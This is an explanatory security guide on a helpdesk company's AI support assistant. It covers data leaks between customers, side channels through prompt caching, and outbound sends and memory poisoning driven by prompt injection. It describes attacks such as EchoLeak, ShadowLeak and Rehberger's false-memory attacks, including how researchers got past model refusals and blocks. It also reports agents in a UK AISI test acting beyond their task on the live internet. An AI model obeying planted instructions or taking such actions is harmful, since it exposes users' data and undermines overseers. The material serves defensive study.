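Other reports from 2026 are weaker. Rambler's *Пользователи DeepSeek начали видеть чужие переписки с ИИ* relayed complaints that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was showing people strangers' chats, but journalists couldn't reproduce the fault and DeepSeek had not commented. In June, 新智元's *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话* reported developers' claims that Anthropic's Claude had returned answers to other people's requests during an outage. These claims don't establish a leak, but such a fault would lie with the model's supplier, so the helpdesk company couldn't repair it. The company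 could at least put a random code in each prompt and discard any answer that doesn't repeat it. That would keep strangers' text out of the shop's replies, but it wouldn't stop the shop's text from going to strangers.

### Oversharing inside one organisation

It is a different problem when an assistant shows an employee something that her own employer never meant her to see. Willison (2024) quotes Jack Berkowitz of Securiti, which sells data-governance software, on assistants that summarise information people "technically have access to but shouldn't have access to". For example, a spreadsheet of salaries may sit unnoticed for years in a folder that the whole company can open, until someone asks the assistant what everyone earns. Willison comments that the system is working exactly as advertised.

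Companies often treat this as a permissions problem because the fix is to correct the folder's permissions. The helpdesk company can't know whether a dental practice wants its receptionist to see the accounts, and two practices might reasonably disagree. But it does know that the bicycle shop should never see the dental practice's records. Microsoft also rates exposing data to another customer as more serious than exposing it within the same customer.

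A bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot illustrates the difference. A safeguard that customers relied on failed but, by Microsoft's account, their data wasn't exposed to strangers. From 21 January 2026, Copilot's chat feature summarised emails that users had written themselves, in their Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when confidentiality labels should have excluded them. Microsoft told Fox News, for *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, that the bug gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and hadn't disclosed how many organisations the bug affected.

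The helpdesk company can't dismiss every internal leak this way. If the assistant searches with wider access than the employee using it has, it can leak data even when the employer has set every permission correctly, and the helpdesk company is at fault. The assistant should search with the employee's own permissions. Some organisations also contain groups that need to be as separate as two companies, such as law firm teams representing opposing clients. The helpdesk company should treat each of these groups as a tenant.

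### What a shared cache can reveal

Another customer's activity can leak even if none of their text appears in a reply. Many model suppliers use prompt caching, which means they store the intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. The model still writes a fresh answer, but the answer starts sooner, and the supplier usually reports how many tokens it reused. If two customers share a cache, one can send a text and learn from the faster start or the token count whether someone recently sent the same text.

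Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, studied this in relays, services that pass many customers' requests to a model supplier. They used two accounts of their own and four requests:

1. The first account sent a long random text, which the cache could not already contain.
2. The second account sent the same text. Any reuse here meant that it could detect what the first account had sent.
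3. The first account sent the text again, to confirm that the cache was working.
4. The second account sent a different random text, to confirm that the supplier wasn't reporting reuse for everything.

The researchers ran five open-source relay programs, sending both customers' requests through one supplier credential. All five leaked with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the OpenAI tests, the reused token counts were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. None of the programs gave customers their own credentials by default. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, 12 of 28 popular model listings leaked on at least one route. One did not leak on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and the researchers did not test the other four.

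The helpdesk company is much like a relay if it sends several hundred businesses' emails to its supplier under one account. It may not be able to get enough separate accounts. Anthropic separates caches by workspace, but Sun and colleagues report a limit of 100 workspaces per organisation. The company could instead add a secret value for each business, known as a salt, so that cached text can match only within that business. If the salt comes after the standing instructions that all the businesses share, the company still saves most of the repeated work. The researchers estimated that this separation would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

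Hiding the token counts and slowing down the answer would be a poor substitute. Two of the same researchers, Sun and Xiao (2026), found in *Where the Savings Go* that when a cached text finishes early, the requests queued behind it start sooner. Their attacker surrounds the text he is testing with tiny requests of his own and watches when those finish.

They replayed recorded traffic on one server running at up to half its capacity. For texts of at least 256 tokens, a single attempt to tell whether the text was cached had an "advantage" of at least 0.98. The advantage is the probability of saying "cached" when the text is cached, minus the probability of saying so when it isn't, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On an idle server, random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time saved by caching to reduce the advantage to 0.1.

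*CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that how exploitable such leaks are depends on the length of the text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware. It proposes a defence that adds ownership marks to cached text, but Sun and Xiao found that these marks created another leak, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. They recommend a separate salt for each group of users that must be kept apart.

This leak doesn't justify blocking the support assistant's launch. The attacker normally has to know the text already, and learns only that someone sent it. Sun and colleagues did recover a hidden eight-word sequence through one commercial relay, but each word came from a list of only four. The bicycle shop's staff also don't see the token counts or exactly when the model starts to answer. The salt is still worth adding because it has little downside. If the helpdesk company ever lets businesses send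 prompts straight to the model and read the usage figures, it should add the salt before releasing that feature.

### Testing with planted records

To test its controls, the helpdesk company can plant a dummy record in each business's data. The dental practice gets an invented patient with an unusual name, an allergy to a drug that doesn't exist, and a unique random code. The bicycle shop gets an invented customer with similarly unusual details and a different code. Testers then send each business questions that should match the other's dummy record, and a program searches the replies for the codes.

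The test for leaked data should cover the prompts, saved notes and caches as well as the replies. If the dental code is in the shop's prompt, the filter has failed even if the model leaves the code out of its reply, and the next reply may include it.

The testers can avoid a false pass by adapting the four requests in *KeyPooling*. A broken search returns nothing to anyone, which looks like perfect isolation. So the testers should ask for the dummy patient through the dental practice, where the record must appear, then through the shop, where it must not, and then through the practice again. They should also ask for a patient who doesn't exist. If the practice can't find its own record, the testers have learned nothing about isolation.

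With 300 businesses, there are 89,700 combinations in which one asks for another's record, so testers will usually have to sample them. Testers should take more care to cover every path through the software than every combination. Sun and colleagues found a relay program that kept customers separate on one of its connections to a supplier but merged them on another. A backup search that runs only when the main one fails also needs its own test.

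Even a thorough test of this sort can miss leaks. A program that looks for an exact code will miss a reply that paraphrases the record, so the dummy patient also has a made-up allergy that a human reader can spot. A test with light traffic would probably have missed the ChatGPT bug, which became serious when cancellations spiked, so testers should send heavy traffic and cancel some requests halfway. Searching replies for the code won't catch leaks through prompt caching, because they don't put the code in anyone's text.

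Planted records are least informative about leaks from fine-tuning. A record that testers add after training can't be in the model's weights, so they would have to plant it in the training data. Even then, failing to extract it might only mean that they asked the wrong question. An exact list of the training data is better evidence than any number of replies that leak nothing.

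## Why do messages sent outside without approval block a launch?

The bicycle shop's assistant has to read customers' orders and addresses to answer their questions, so separating the businesses' records doesn't protect those customers from the shop's own assistant. The helpdesk company can still control where the data goes next. An outbound send is any action that carries data outside the organisation, and it is usually the last chance for ordinary code or a member of staff to stop a theft.

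### How a stranger gets the customer list

Suppose a stranger emails the shop with instructions hidden in a complaint. The model follows them and requests a customer search, which the software runs because looking up customers is part of the assistant's job. The model then calls the mail tool to email the customer list to the stranger, and the tool sends it.

Only the model has malfunctioned, by following the wrong person's instructions. The log shows the assistant reading a message, looking something up and replying, as it does in normal use.

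*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its usual name. An agent has the lethal trifecta if it can access private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data outside. Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any such agent. A single tool can provide all three abilities. For example, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offered a connector that could read private code and public problem reports, which anyone can file, and could also publish proposed changes.

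Willison lists 14 cases of this kind of theft that researchers reported between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack, Anthropic and others. He collects successful attacks, so the list can't show how often such attacks fail. Almost all the vendors fixed the flaw promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by.

The alternative is to block malicious emails as they arrive. Willison distrusts products sold for this purpose, because their vendors tend to advertise that they stop 95% of attacks. If each email independently had a 5% chance of getting through, a stranger who sent fifty would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

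Removing any one part of the trifecta stops the attack. The shop can't stop strangers from writing to it, and an assistant that couldn't see orders would be of little use, so the shop has to restrict the assistant's outgoing messages.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

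- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must not operate autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. The rule is broader than the trifecta because "change state" covers a cancelled order or an unauthorised refund as well as a leak.

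Meta describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises new messages, searches the user's inbox for context, and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam message instructing the bot to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Meta gives three designs that would stop this, each of which removes one of the bot's properties.

In the BC design, Email-Bot reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, to keep the spam from reaching the model. This would be useless for the bicycle shop, whose customers are mostly strangers. The filter can also fail, because a close friend may forward someone else's message or lose control of their account.

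In the AC design, Email-Bot can read and send anything but has no sensitive data to steal. Meta suggests a test environment as one place to run such an agent. An assistant that answered questions using the shop's public help pages would also fit this design.

In the AB design, Email-Bot reads both the spam and the inbox, but it can send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This is the natural design for the support assistant.

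An agent can also change designs during a session. For example, it might research something on the web with no access to private data, and then have its outside communication disabled before it opens internal systems. Communication must stay off for the rest of the session, because the agent's context then contains both a stranger's text and private data. If communication were restored, the stranger's text could cause the agent to send the private data out.

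Meta says that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. That holds only if code removes the property the system is supposed to lack, so instructing the model never to write to strangers wouldn't be enough.

The rule's main weakness is that it seems to imply any two properties are safe together. An agent with A and C but no private data can still do damage if a stranger gets it to cancel orders or publish abuse in the shop's name. Meta partly addresses this by including sensitive systems as well as private data in B, so an agent that can cancel real orders has all three properties and needs supervision. But this depends on how a team interprets "sensitive", and a team eager to launch has a reason to decide that its order system doesn't qualify. The rule works better as a minimum condition for letting an agent act alone than as proof that the agent is safe.

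Meta says its rule addresses the worst consequences of prompt injection, but not an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or lesser harms such as misinformation in a reply. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail if, for example, a user confirms a warning without considering it. Some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as background tasks that run when nobody is available to approve an action. The rule also counts an agent's properties only within a single session, so an assistant with persistent memory could read a stranger's text in one session and act on it in a later one without violating the rule.

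### Data can leave without an email

Locking down the mail tool may not be enough to deal with property C. Willison describes the ways a tool can pass data out as "almost limitless", and most of them don't look like messages.

The most common way for data to get out without approval is in a web address. When a browser requests a page, it sends the site the page's full address, and the site usually keeps a record of it. A model can write an address that ends with a customer's name and postcode, and the site's owner receives both as soon as anything opens that address.

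If the address is behind a link, the data leaves only when someone clicks it. If the address belongs to an image, the program displaying the model's answer normally requests the image immediately, which sends the data without a click. Web forms can also send data, and Meta counts filling them in as external communication.

Public posts can also leak private data, so even permission to reply to a support ticket can be dangerous. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recounts an attack on a business that copied support tickets from the public into the system where its staff tracked their work. The attacker filed a ticket asking for text resembling login credentials. When an employee's AI assistant read the ticket, it found some credentials and posted them on the ticket as a public comment.

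Meta's hypothetical travel assistant can open web addresses that a trusted source has returned, but never one it has constructed itself. This prevents it from sending out a customer's postcode by adding it to an address.

The support assistant's second launch blocker, which concerns customers' data going to "any address", therefore has to cover web addresses, forms and comments as well as email.

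### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email the people who do. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how researchers at Aim Labs turned this into a theft that required no click:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email whose instructions appear to address a human reader. Microsoft's detector for prompt injection lets it through.
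2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. The email covers many common topics, so Copilot is likely to retrieve it along with genuine documents.
3. The model follows the email and puts sensitive information into the address of an image. Microsoft's software strips outside links and images from answers, but it doesn't recognise one of the ways of writing them.
4. The employee's browser displays the answer and automatically requests the image.
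5. The browser accepts images only from approved sites, and the attacker's isn't one. But a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list will fetch other addresses on request, and it passes the data to the attacker's server.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chats and retrieved files. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, a Microsoft service in effect fetched the stolen data for Copilot.

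Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public record of the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, Ravia reports. The patch and the high score suggest that Aim didn't exaggerate the danger, even though it sold protection against such attacks.

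Deterministic controls can fail, as two did in EchoLeak. The link filter missed a format, and the list of approved sites restricted which site the browser contacted first, not where the data ended up. However, an engineer could repair both defects, unlike the model's tendency to follow instructions.

The ShadowLeak attack sent data out by a different route. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources before it writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstrates the attack on a user who connects Deep Research to Gmail and asks it to study the day's messages. One message contains instructions the user may be unable to see, for example white text on a white background. The agent finds an employee's name and address in another email and opens a URL that contains them. It doesn't ask for confirmation, and nothing appears on the user's screen.

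The agent refused a plain request to send the data, and then a disguised one. The researchers got past these refusals by rewriting the email a few times. Later versions worked some of the time, and the final one worked every time in repeated tests.

EchoLeak's data left through the employee's browser, but ShadowLeak's left directly from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer couldn't have detected it by monitoring its own network. Radware also found no restriction on which sites the agent could contact. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. The helpdesk company is in OpenAI's position. The assistant's tools run on the company's servers, so the bicycle shop can't monitor them and the company has to restrict them.

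Microsoft disclosed three more flaws that could leak data from Copilot on 7 May 2026. Two were in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat (Microsoft, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*). The third, CVE-2026-33111, was in Copilot Chat for the Edge browser (MITRE, *Copilot Chat (Microsoft Edge) Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). Each scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker could exploit it without logging in or needing the user to do anything. Microsoft rated the first two Critical, and GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-33111* (2026) lists the same rating for the third. Microsoft fixed the Business Chat flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported that nobody had exploited them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Edge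 flaw.

How the data got out is less clear, because Microsoft published only a general category for each flaw. In CVE-2026-26164, special characters in one component's output could act as commands in the next. That is consistent with an attack like EchoLeak, where the model's answer makes the browser fetch something, but also with other attacks. The advisories are better evidence that such leaks keep being found than of how they work. A Microsoft employee was among the finders of both Business Chat flaws, so Microsoft does some of the searching itself. Another flaw followed on 4 June, in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

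### Sends that nobody asked for

An assistant can also send data to the wrong place without any attacker. If the shop has two customers called John Smith, the model might pick the wrong one's address. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers such damaging actions whatever the cause, such as a malicious email, a badly written prompt or a poor model.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents take action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation. These actions were not part of the agents' task. AISI counted 19 of them, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

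In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to try to influence the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, an agent also sent people messages and files through a file-transfer service to try to get them or their coding tools to run the contents. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and left behind login details that agents in later runs found and used.

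AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, with one model responsible for nearly all the actions, doesn't show how often the bicycle shop's support assistant will misbehave. AISI gave seven models a hacking task, switched off the filters that normally prevent misuse, and deliberately turned on internet access so that the agents could fetch their own tools. Scientific American reported that the agents didn't break out of their sandboxes. According to the technical report that Willison quotes in *Incident Report*, it is also uncertain how far the model realised that its targets were real.

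But how the messages got out is relevant. AISI gave the agents internet access for one purpose, and they used it for others. AISI learned of this only on 28 July, three days after the tests began, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It contained the incident within about an hour, but the messages had already been sent. It then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that before resuming them, AISI tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reviewed how it designs the tests.

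The support assistant's mail tool is also a channel built for one purpose that would serve for others. The second blocker, as it stands, applies only when a stranger's email causes the send. A better version would leave the cause out:

> The assistant can send a customer's data to any destination outside the business, other than the address on that customer's file, without a staff member approving both the data and the destination.

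The new wording covers both the wrong John Smith and the malicious email. It needn't make the company's work harder, because code can compare the data with the destination without determining why the model chose them.

### Comparing the controls

OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the plug-in its developer chose can also send them. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP suggests that the developer could switch to a plug-in that can't send, log in to the mail service with read-only access, or require the user to press "send" on every draft.

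The first two are the strongest because they leave no sending function to misuse. A team should always check whether it can use either one, since tools often come with functions that the feature doesn't need. But answering email is the support assistant's job, so the helpdesk company has to restrict sending rather than remove it.

In a draft-only design, the assistant writes replies and staff send them. This stops every email that staff don't release, but EchoLeak shows a gap. If the draft contains an image, the employee's browser may request it as soon as the draft appears, before the employee has approved anything. The screen should show drafts as plain text and load nothing from outside.

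With fixed recipients, the mail tool sends only to addresses on file. Ideally, the code fills in the address from the customer's record, so the model doesn't choose the recipient. The assistant must not be able to edit that record, or a stranger could get it to change the address before sending the reply.

Even so, an attacker can get his address onto the list by buying a bicycle bell, then write in and ask for every other customer's details. The company therefore has to restrict which records the assistant can read as well as whom it can email. When a customer emails, the search should return only that customer's record.

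The company can restrict web requests by blocking known bad sites or by permitting only known good ones. Blocking bad sites is nearly worthless because an attacker can register a new one in minutes. Permitting only good sites is much better, but someone has to check that none of them will forward requests to other sites, as the Teams service did. The support assistant doesn't need to browse the web, so the company can leave out the browsing tool.

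One safeguard is for the code to remove the mail tool once untrusted text enters the prompt. This suits an agent that reads such text only occasionally. The support assistant starts every session with a customer's email, so it would lose the tool before it could use it.

The company could avoid this by splitting the work. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends dividing a job into stages that each lack some part of the trifecta, with a person reading what passes between them. For the shop, one session without access to records could read the email and output only a category, such as "refund status", from a fixed list. A second session, which never sees the email, could then look up the order and write the reply. The fixed list matters because a free-text summary could carry the stranger's instructions into the second session.

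**Data-flow tracking** software labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the labels before every send. In April 2025, Willison called one such design, CaMeL, a promising new direction. If the label on Anna's order permits only her address, the software blocks the order from being sent to the man with the bicycle bell, even if the model issues the command to send it.

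When a model rewrites the data, code can't tell which words of the draft came from which record, so the safe course is to give the draft every restriction that applied to anything in the prompt. If two customers' orders are in the same prompt, the assistant can't send the draft to either of them. Developers can avoid this by starting a new session for each customer, but some legitimate jobs, such as telling Anna that another customer has returned the bicycle she wanted, will need a special rule or a person.

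Label tracking also doesn't protect the plan itself. A personal assistant can plan its actions from its owner's request before it reads anything untrusted. In the bicycle shop, the request comes from a stranger, so the company would have to write the permitted plans in advance.

| Control | What it stops | What can still get through | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Emails that staff haven't released | Bad drafts that staff release, and images that load with the draft | Staff handle every reply |
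| Fixed recipients | Mail to addresses not on file | Other people's data, if an attacker is also a customer | New enquirers wait for staff |
| Permitted sites only | Web requests to unknown sites | Data that a permitted site passes on | Someone has to vet the list |
| No sending after untrusted content | Any send later in the session | Instructions that reach another session through a summary or a saved note | The assistant can't answer email by itself |
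| Data-flow tracking | Data going to anyone its label excludes | False or abusive text that contains no protected data | More development work, and some ordinary tasks fail |

For the support assistant, fixing the recipients and limiting search to one customer's record would remove most of the risk. Together, these controls are a simple form of data-flow tracking, with one label per session. The company could launch with both controls, no web access, and staff approval for everything else.

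OWASP also suggests limiting how many emails an agent can send in a given time, which reduces the damage without preventing it. Such a limit would slow an assistant that was emailing every customer, but it wouldn't stop a single email containing the whole customer list unless the company also limited the length of each email.

Only the agent's builder can apply controls of this kind. Willison warns that people who assemble their own agents from separately made tools can't rely on the vendors to protect them, and that their only safe option is to avoid the trifecta entirely. If the helpdesk company lets shops connect their own tools to the assistant, it has to repeat the analysis for every combination of tools it allows.

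### How much is an approval worth?

In the AISI incident, the malicious code needed a maintainer's approval, and the maintainer rejected it despite the agent's invented identities. An agent also sent files and messages directly to people, without anyone approving them first.

This is one good decision by one reviewer, and his circumstances made it easier. Maintainers expect to turn down contributions from strangers, and they read the code because that is their job. An employee at the bicycle shop, by contrast, would be approving replies that are nearly always fine.

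Suppose the assistant drafts 100 replies a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The employee would see a malicious one about every 100 days, after approving thousands of good ones. Reading every reply properly would take 50 minutes a day at 30 seconds each, and skipping the reading would almost never cause a visible problem. Meta mentions that blind confirmation can make a sound design fail, though it doesn't say how common this is. It probably isn't rare in a job like this one.

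The best remedy is to ask staff for approval less often. If the code handles routine replies to the address on file, staff might review only three or four messages a day, each unusual enough to deserve a look. Requiring approval for every message looks stricter but probably catches fewer problems.

The reviewer also has to be able to understand what is being sent. In ShadowLeak, the agent encoded the employee's name and address before sending them in a web address. If OpenAI had asked the employee to approve that web address, he would have seen a plausible site name followed by gibberish. The approval screen should show the data in readable form, and the software should refuse to send anything it can't display that way. It should also send exactly the version the reviewer saw, so that the model can't change the message after it is approved.

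Finally, the reviewer can believe the same false story that led the model to draft the reply. Suppose a man writes that he is collecting his wife's bicycle and needs her new address. The assistant drafts a reply that includes it, and the employee believes him. Shops faced this risk before they had assistants, but the assistant makes it slightly worse. The employee used to have to look up the address herself, which gave her time to wonder why he didn't know it. Now she only has to press a button to send the finished reply. The company can prompt her to pause by marking which details come from the customer's file and warning her when the recipient isn't the customer.

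Meta hopes that "oversight agents" will eventually take over some approvals, particularly for tasks that run in the background. A second model has the advantage over the employee of not getting bored after 9,999 good drafts. But it isn't an independent check if it reads the stranger's email, so it can't yet replace her where her approval is the only reason the launch isn't blocked.

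## Why does memory written from untrusted instructions block a launch?

Even if the support assistant can email only the address on a customer's file, it can still save notes, and a stranger can use those notes to influence later conversations he never sees.

### How one email affects many conversations

Suppose a man emails the bicycle shop about tyres and includes an instruction to record that the shop now handles refunds through another website. The model reads the email and outputs a request to save this as a note, and the software saves it. A week later, a customer asks for a refund. The software adds the note to her prompt, and the assistant sends her to the man's website, which asks for her card number.

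An ordinary prompt injection has to succeed every time the attacker wants something, but the man's email had to succeed only once because the note then affects one customer after another. Deleting the email doesn't help, because the note no longer depends on it. The customer has no reason to be suspicious, because she wrote to the right shop with an ordinary question. An employee who reviews her conversation won't find anything malicious in her email.

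In some products, the model that answers the email also decides what to save, and it requests each save through a tool. In others, such as those that use the memory software Mem0, a separate program reads the conversation and picks out what to keep. The company then has to test both programs, because the second may save something that the first ignored.

### Who can write to each kind of store

Saved facts are short statements about a user, such as "This customer prefers email." The user can add one by asking, but so can anyone else whose text the model reads. Saved facts are the easiest kind of memory to check because ChatGPT and similar products let users view and delete them.

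Conversation summaries are harder to control because nobody requests them. The software condenses each session so that a later one can continue it. Anyone whose words appear in the conversation contributes to the summary, including the author of any document the user shared.

A retrieval database holds old cases or documents for the software to search. Someone can add a record to it without making the model save anything. If the support assistant can search the shop's old emails, the email archive is such a database, and anyone can add to it by emailing the shop.

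Coding agents often keep their own notes and instruction files. They read a file of project rules at the start of a session and may be able to edit it. The project's developers write to this file, and an outsider can also do so indirectly if the agent reads the outsider's text while working. A false entry is especially dangerous because the model treats the file's contents as instructions.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of these attacks, found that saving and retrieving memories more freely makes agents better at long tasks but easier to attack. The support assistant's tasks are short, so it can probably manage with a few saved facts about each customer.

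### Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

In 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried to plant false memories through a shared Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. He reported the results in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. The document and the image worked. The web page didn't at first, and Rehberger suspected that OpenAI's code was switching off the memory tool after ChatGPT had read a page. But he got around this block a few times, for example by having the page request a picture as well as a memory. He concluded that the block probably depended on a model's judgement.

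Rehberger reported in May 2024 that untrusted content could plant memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He then combined the problem with a known leak. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a web page plants a memory that makes ChatGPT's Mac app leak everything the user types, in that conversation and every later one, through the address of an invisible image. OpenAI closed the image route in the app in September 2024, but websites and documents could still plant memories.

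Google's assistant, Gemini, had a stricter defence and generally didn't use sensitive tools while processing untrusted data. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got past it by delaying the save. When the user asks for a summary of a document, hidden text in the document makes Gemini include in its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user gives a particular ordinary reply. When the user gives that reply, Gemini saves the facts as if the user had asked it to.

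Rehberger had reported the delaying technique to Google more than a year before he used it on the memory tool. Techzine reports that Google responded to an earlier version by restricting links, which closed the known way of getting data out. According to Techzine, Google took no further steps against the delayed action. Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, and Google rated it low in likelihood and impact.

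That rating is defensible for a personal assistant, because the victim has to open a malicious document, continue the conversation, and miss the notice that Gemini displays when it saves something. The bicycle shop has none of this protection, because its assistant opens strangers' emails all day and the customer who gets the wrong answer can't see the shop's notes.

Other researchers kept finding ways to write to ChatGPT's memory. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes an attack through comments on popular websites. ChatGPT used a separate component, SearchGPT, to read the web, but the two could exchange free text, so a comment could make SearchGPT pass instructions to ChatGPT. In Radware's *ZombieAgent* (January 2026), a shared file plants a memory that makes ChatGPT leak data before answering each of the user's questions.

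### Companies that plant recommendations

These attacks were demonstrations, but businesses have since tried something similar on the public. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies, including health and financial services firms and one security vendor.

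Most of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the companies' websites. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requests a summary of the page, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for adding these buttons advertises them as a way to get cited more often.

Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The findings show that ordinary companies are willing to try this, but not how many assistants now give biased advice.

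The buttons may also get around a rule that lets the assistant save only what the user asks it to save. Their links put the prompt in the box where the user types, so the software may treat it as the user's own request. Code that enforces the rule has to distinguish text the user typed from text a link filled in.

### Do ordinary entries protect the store?

Experiments that start with an empty memory may exaggerate the danger of a planted entry, because it has no other entries to compete with. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patients. The agent saves past questions and answers as examples in a memory that all the staff share. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions that create a false link between two patients' records. When a colleague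 later asks about one patient, the agent may answer with the other's data. In an earlier study, this attack, called MINJA, planted its entries more than 95% of the time and produced the wrong answer more than 70% of the time on most datasets.

When the agent's memory was empty, Sunil and colleagues' attacks succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. After the researchers added six ordinary entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%. The agent retrieved only the three entries whose spelling was closest to the question, so with GPT-4o-mini the genuine entries often took the place of the false ones. Llama still received the false entries but followed the genuine examples.

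This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one pair of patients and two small models. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with a weaker attacker and a different result. The attacker controls only a document that the user shares with the assistant, and can't see the memory or take part in the later conversation. The test covered 700 combinations of documents and false memories on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

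The researchers measured three steps separately. When GPT-5.5 controlled its own memory tool, it saved 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs. The researchers then mixed false memories with ordinary ones and asked questions on related topics. For GPT-5.5, a program that selects relevant memories picked the false one in 92% of cases. Once the false memory was in the prompt, it affected the reply in 54% of cases. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 50%. Across the six models, the researchers reported overall rates of 41% to 74% for related questions.

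The range was wider, 3% to 66%, for memories meant to make an agent take an action, such as uploading files to the attacker. The low end reflects Claude Sonnet 4.6 saving only 6.5% of such memories, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. But Claude still saved 64% of the false preferences, so choosing a better model would reduce the risk without removing it. The researchers also repeated 25 of their successful attacks on ChatGPT's and Claude's public websites, and 24 worked on each. This confirms that real products are vulnerable, but it doesn't give a success rate for new attacks because the researchers picked ones that had already worked.

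The two studies probably got different results because ordinary entries protect a store only if they contradict the false one. The hospital agent had genuine entries about the same patient. But nothing contradicts a false note that the user prefers a certain brand unless the user has already named another. Some products, including ChatGPT, also put every saved memory into the prompt, so other entries can't displace the false one.

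Questions on unrelated topics rarely triggered the false memories in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, with overall success rates between 0% and 5%. This is less reassuring for the bicycle shop than for someone who uses one assistant for many unrelated topics. The shop's customers mostly write about orders, refunds and deliveries, so a false note about refunds will be relevant several times a day.

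*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems under attack, where the attacker's only access was a single malicious tool result. Some test runs began with an average of 48 ordinary conversations to fill the memory store. All five systems were susceptible, to different degrees, and tailoring the attack to the system made it more effective. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that planted memories shifted the answers of ten undefended agents in 55% to 67% of cases. Entries from tool results or other agents did more harm than entries from the user's own input.

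### Correct-looking work and slow decay

A planted note is hard to tolerate because it can keep affecting the assistant without making it behave oddly. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how noticeable and how lasting these effects are in two coding and general-purpose agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, each running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, an outside note makes the agent save a rule that names a different company as the recipient of travel expenses. The researchers then delete the note and start a new session. When the user asks for an ordinary expense summary, the agent produces one with the wrong recipient.

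After the agents saved a rule from outside content, they followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions. On average across the four combinations, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and did nothing that looked abnormal in 56% of the sessions. Monitoring for failed tasks or strange behaviour would therefore miss most of the successful attacks.

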